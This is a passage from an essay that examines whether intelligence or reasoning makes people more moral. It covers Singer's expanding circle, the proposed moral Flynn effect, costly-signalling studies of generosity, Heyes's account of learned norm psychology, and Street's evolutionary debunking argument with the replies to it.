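In the third step, Singer has to rule out principles that are impartial but don't give equal weight to everyone's interests, such as "never lie" or "everyone should look after himself". He asks why anybody should accept them. If they benefit everyone, their real basis is equal concern for interests. If they are only someone's preference, they should count no more than other preferences. And if they are supposed to be true whatever anyone wants, we need an account of what such truths are, which Singer thought nobody had given. But a critic can ask the same about Singer's own principle. If it is only a preference, it has no special authority over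 other preferences, and if it is more than that, Singer needs the kind of moral truth he found mysterious.

The fourth step has a gap too. Someone can answer that his fellow citizens have paid taxes and fought beside him, and that foreigners haven't. That reason appeals to reciprocity rather than to "it is my society". A person who notices an inconsistency could also remove it by caring less about his neighbours instead of more about foreigners.

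Singer's historical examples do not settle whether reasoning caused the moral changes he describes. In 1790 the French National Assembly abolished a law under which the state confiscated a dead foreigner's property, because it thought the law contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Napoleonic Code limited this protection to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, and France removed that limit only in 1819. Singer sees this as reason gradually prevailing over narrower loyalties. But self-interest could also explain it, since a country benefits when foreigners can safely invest there.

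He makes a stronger case with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in America. Myrdal observed that white Americans found their racial views harder to maintain when other people challenged them, because they also professed principles that applied to everyone. This kind of change doesn't require unusual intelligence. If people improve because others argue with them, a whole society could become fairer while its cleverest members remained no better than the rest.

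The last step is the hardest to derive from the need to justify oneself, because a pig cannot ask for a reason, so the step must rest on consistency alone. Singer also says he is describing how a group would reason about its shared morality, and that what is rational for an individual is a separate question. So even if every step were sound, a selfish person could follow the argument and still not care.

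### Whether rising test scores made people more moral

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that people's moral thinking improved during the twentieth century because their abstract thinking improved. In many countries, scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Big Think notes that the largest gains were in abstract skills such as analogies and pattern matching, and that Pinker accused earlier generations of "moral stupidity" for thinking of other groups as less than human.

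Flynn told a story that illustrates Pinker's point. He and his brother asked their father, who was born in the nineteenth century and had racist views, how he would feel if he woke up black. Their father replied that this was a stupid question, because nobody had ever woken up black. A person who will not take hypotheticals seriously is hard to persuade with an argument that starts by asking him to imagine being someone else.

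Pinker said only that the idea of a "moral Flynn effect" was "not crazy". Michael Shermer, in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, goes further and claims that better abstract reasoning has improved people's moral reasoning. He points out that people have known the Golden Rule for thousands of years but used to apply it much more narrowly.

*Swords into Syllogisms*, in The New Atlantis, observes that these changes are too recent to be due to biological evolution. Schooling is a more likely cause, but schools may have taught tolerance directly as well as abstract thinking. Wealth, travel and contact with foreigners, among other things, also rose during the century.

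We also don't know how much more intelligent people became. Taken at face value, the scores imply that the average person a century ago would have had an IQ of about 70 by today's standards, which hardly anyone believes. People may have improved mainly at the kinds of problem that appear in the tests. This weakens Pinker's argument less than it seems to, because he needs only an improvement in abstract thinking. But it makes the rise in scores a poor guide to the effects of general intelligence.

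The timing does not fit well either. Germany was one of the best-educated countries when it carried out the Holocaust. Test scores have fallen among Norwegian men born after 1975, yet Norway introduced same-sex marriage in 2009. Two countries cannot refute a general trend, but they show that moral attitudes do not always track education or test scores.

Schwitzgebel, who studied the behaviour of ethics professors, complained instead that Pinker's book congratulates educated Western liberals on being who they are, as quoted in IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies*. If we measure moral progress by how closely people agree with us, we will find that people like us have made the most progress.

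### Giving as a signal of ability

Another theory links intelligence to generosity without supposing that intelligent people reason better about morality. According to costly signalling theory, an animal or person can advertise a hidden quality by doing something that would be too great a burden for anyone without it. For example, someone who hangs a Picasso in the living room must be rich. *Prenatal Testosterone, Personality, and Economic Behavior* (Millet, 2007) applies this theory to giving. Intelligent people can expect to earn more later, so they can better afford to give money away now, and their generosity could show others that they are intelligent.

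He and Siegfried Dewitte tested part of this idea with 169 students. Each student believed they were joining a group of four players, each with 40 points. If the group put at least 100 points into a shared fund, every player got 40 back, so a fair contribution was 25. After seeing the group fall short twice, first by 5 points and then by 2, 42 students gave more than 25. They scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a pattern-completion test than those who gave 25 or less.

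However, giving more may have been in a player's own interest. A player who gave 28 and brought the total up to 100 would end with 52 points, whereas one who gave 25 while the group fell just short would end with 15. To address this, Millet and Dewitte asked other students to rank ways of dividing imaginary points with a stranger. Those who most liked the generous option again scored higher than those who liked it least. But in the example Millet gives, a student who gave the stranger 550 points kept 500, the same as with an equal split, so he gave up nothing by being generous rather than fair.

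Giving can signal intelligence only if people who see it conclude that the giver is intelligent, and neither study tested whether they do. They may instead conclude that the giver intends to cooperate. *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay, 2007) suggests that public generosity can show this intention, which helps the giver find good partners. When choosing a business partner, knowing whether someone intends to cooperate seems at least as useful as knowing their IQ.

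Even if generosity evolved as a signal, generous people need not be showing off. Millet distinguishes the evolutionary function of a behaviour from what prompts it in a particular person. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors get energy, but a child eats a biscuit because it is sweet. Similarly, a woman may send money to a famine appeal because the pictures upset her, even if her capacity to be upset spread because it made her ancestors attractive partners.

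### Whether people inherit or learn moral thinking

All of these theories assume that selection shaped our moral psychology fairly directly. Many researchers believe that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for learning and following social rules. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) proposes instead that people learn to think about norms from their culture. She describes this thinking in terms of three kinds of behaviour: complying with norms, enforcing them on others, and commenting on what is right or wrong. For example, when a child snatches a toy, others protest. She learns to protest when others snatch, and eventually picks up words such as "unfair" from the people around her.

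Those who favour inherited mechanisms can point to a 2008 experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues, in which three-year-olds objected when a puppet played a new game the wrong way, although it had not harmed them. Heyes's defenders can answer that children of that age have already had three years of correction from adults. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare children who had received very different amounts of correction.

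If Heyes is right, intelligence might help children learn their society's rules sooner, whether those rules are kind or cruel. Her account is also compatible with Singer's, since people who comment on each other's conduct are beginning to ask for reasons. General abilities to learn and talk would then have evolved, and people would have used them to develop moral argument.

### Whether evolution undermines moral beliefs

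Explaining where moral beliefs came from can also cast doubt on them. In 2006 Sharon Street argued that natural selection would have pushed us towards many of our present values whether or not they were true. Parents who thought their children's lives were worth protecting left more descendants than parents who didn't. Charles Darwin had similarly written that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

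Street argues that evolution poses a dilemma for moral realists. If natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for it to have led us to the right values. Realists could say that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, but Street argues that this explains less than a simpler theory, that selection favoured values which led people to act in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. A belief about where a lion is hiding helps someone survive only if it is roughly true, whereas parents who believe they ought to feed their children are more likely to feed them, and so to pass on their genes, whether or not the belief is true.

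Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that the argument does not affect every moral belief equally. Selection can easily explain why we favour ourselves, our families and people who return favours. The belief that a stranger's welfare matters as much as our own is harder to explain this way, because anyone who acted on it would probably have left fewer descendants. They concluded that this belief, which they called universal benevolence, comes from reason. In his preface to the 2011 edition of *The Expanding Circle*, Singer had written that he was more open to the idea of moral truth than he had been thirty years earlier.

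The reply works only if nothing besides reason could explain the belief. But people could have come to believe in universal benevolence by extending feelings that evolved for their relatives, or learned it from religions that spread partly by welcoming strangers. So we cannot conclude that reason produced a belief just because the belief did not help our ancestors reproduce.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane points out that debunking arguments try to show only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. He also argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply is self-defeating. To act on universal benevolence, we need to know what is good or bad for people, and the most obvious answer is that suffering is bad. But selection can easily explain that belief, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon have died. If an evolutionary explanation discredits our partiality to our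 children, such an explanation seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad as well. If we can defend that belief some other way, we may be able to defend partiality too.

Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that people can discover one moral truth by reasoning, this establishes only the first premise of the argument that intelligence leads to goodness. It doesn't show that reasoning makes anyone want to act on that truth. A father may work out that a stranger's child matters as much as his own daughter. If he then sends money to help that child, his motive may be the same tenderness he first felt for his daughter, a feeling that evolved long before anyone could follow the argument.
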